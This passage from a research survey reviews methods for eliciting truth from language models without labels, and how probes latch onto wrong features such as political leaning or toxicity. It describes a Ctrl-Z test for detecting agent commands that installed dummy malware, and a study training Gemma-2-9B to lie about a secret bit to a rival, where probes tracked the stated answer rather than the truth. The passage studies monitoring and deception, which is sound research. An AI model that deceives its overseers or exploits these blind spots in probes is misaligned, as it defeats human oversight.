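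Other datasets also had competing features. LIAR contains political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt was about political leaning. The same was true of every method except the PCA ensembles even when the prompt was about factual correctness. Something similar happened with Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except the bootstrapped prompt matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

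The labelled number comparisons helped little on these datasets, probably because the comparisons have no political leaning or toxicity. A probe that also responds to political leaning is just as accurate on such examples, so training on their labels does not penalize that response.

On GSM8K, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when every training solution was correct, as expected. When every training solution was wrong, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better. They should have failed in that case too, because every text that calls a solution true is then false, and vice versa, so subtracting the two averages should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording.

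For a more practical test, Canavan and colleagues used Ctrl-Z, a set of command sequences that an AI agent ran on a computer, some of which installed dummy malware. When 99 or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached an AUC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On the 8B model the same probe reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that results were already poor with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as length.

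The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores and give the maths solutions very high or very low ones. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

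where $G$ and $P$ are the scores for maths and politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. The ideal is close to 100%, and two identical distributions give 50%. With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores have two-thirds of the variance of the maths scores. Some probes had mainly learned to separate maths from politics. The bootstrapped prompt ended up treating all the liberal opinions as correct.

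Ensembles and labelled easy examples helped in some cases, but no method was reliable across all the tests. The researchers left out methods that fine-tune the model, and some of their mixtures are artificial. Without clean labels, someone using these methods on a real task would have no direct way to notice such failures.

### What even noisy labels add

The prompts for LIAR asked for factual correctness, but most methods still followed political leaning. Labels are more specific evidence of which feature a person wants. Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression with clean labels worked well in all their experiments, even with "Banana" or Alice's opinion in the prompt. A cue inserted at random matches only about half of the labels, so using it does little to help the classifier fit them.

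A small number of labels is enough to determine which end of a direction means "true". If the direction is accurate and 30% of the labels are randomly wrong, a majority vote among 25 labels picks the wrong end less than 2% of the time. One method that AI agents devised for Anthropic used weak labels in this way.

Choosing between features takes more labels, especially if the wrong one is more salient. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior, meaning a judgement of how plausible each pattern of answers is before any labels arrive. Suppose that on the maths problems this prior makes "the professor agrees with it" 1,000 times more likely to be the wanted feature than "it is correct". The professor is right half the time, so the two features differ on 40 out of 80 problems. If 30% of the labels are randomly wrong, about 28 of those 40 labels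 match the correct solution and 12 match the professor. For a learner that knows the error rate, each label changes the odds by a factor of $0.7/0.3$, so together they change the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{28-12} \approx 770{,}000.$$

The correct feature is now about 770 times more likely than the professor's opinion. This calculation only loosely resembles real training, but it shows how 80 poor labels can overcome a large difference in salience.

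Now suppose the annotators label every problem correctly when the professor is right, but follow the professor 60% of the time when the professor is wrong. Their labels are still 70% correct overall. On the 40 problems where the features differ, however, 24 labels match the professor and only 16 match the correct solution. If the learner still assumes random errors, the odds move by a factor of about 880 towards the professor. If the annotators followed the professor on half of those problems, the labels would not move the odds.

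Which examples people label matters as well as how many. Mahbub and colleagues asked people to answer the survey questions where ICM was least certain, which helped substantially more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. Mallen and Belrose had found no clear benefit from choosing uncertain examples, so the advantage may depend on the task.

Even perfect labels cannot separate two features that agree on every labelled example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained on the true bit in those conversations had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it had learned the answer the model should give rather than the true bit. Adding labelled conversations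 with the rival raised the AUC to 1.000.

Ambiguous labels do not always lead to the wrong feature. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes both scored 100% on the ally's conversations, but their AUCs on the same conversations with the rival were 0.080 and 0.986. No one could have told from the ally's labels which probe to trust. The improvement to 1.000 may come partly from having twice as many training examples. The task was also easy in one respect, because the prompt stated the secret bit and the probe may have read a stored copy of it.
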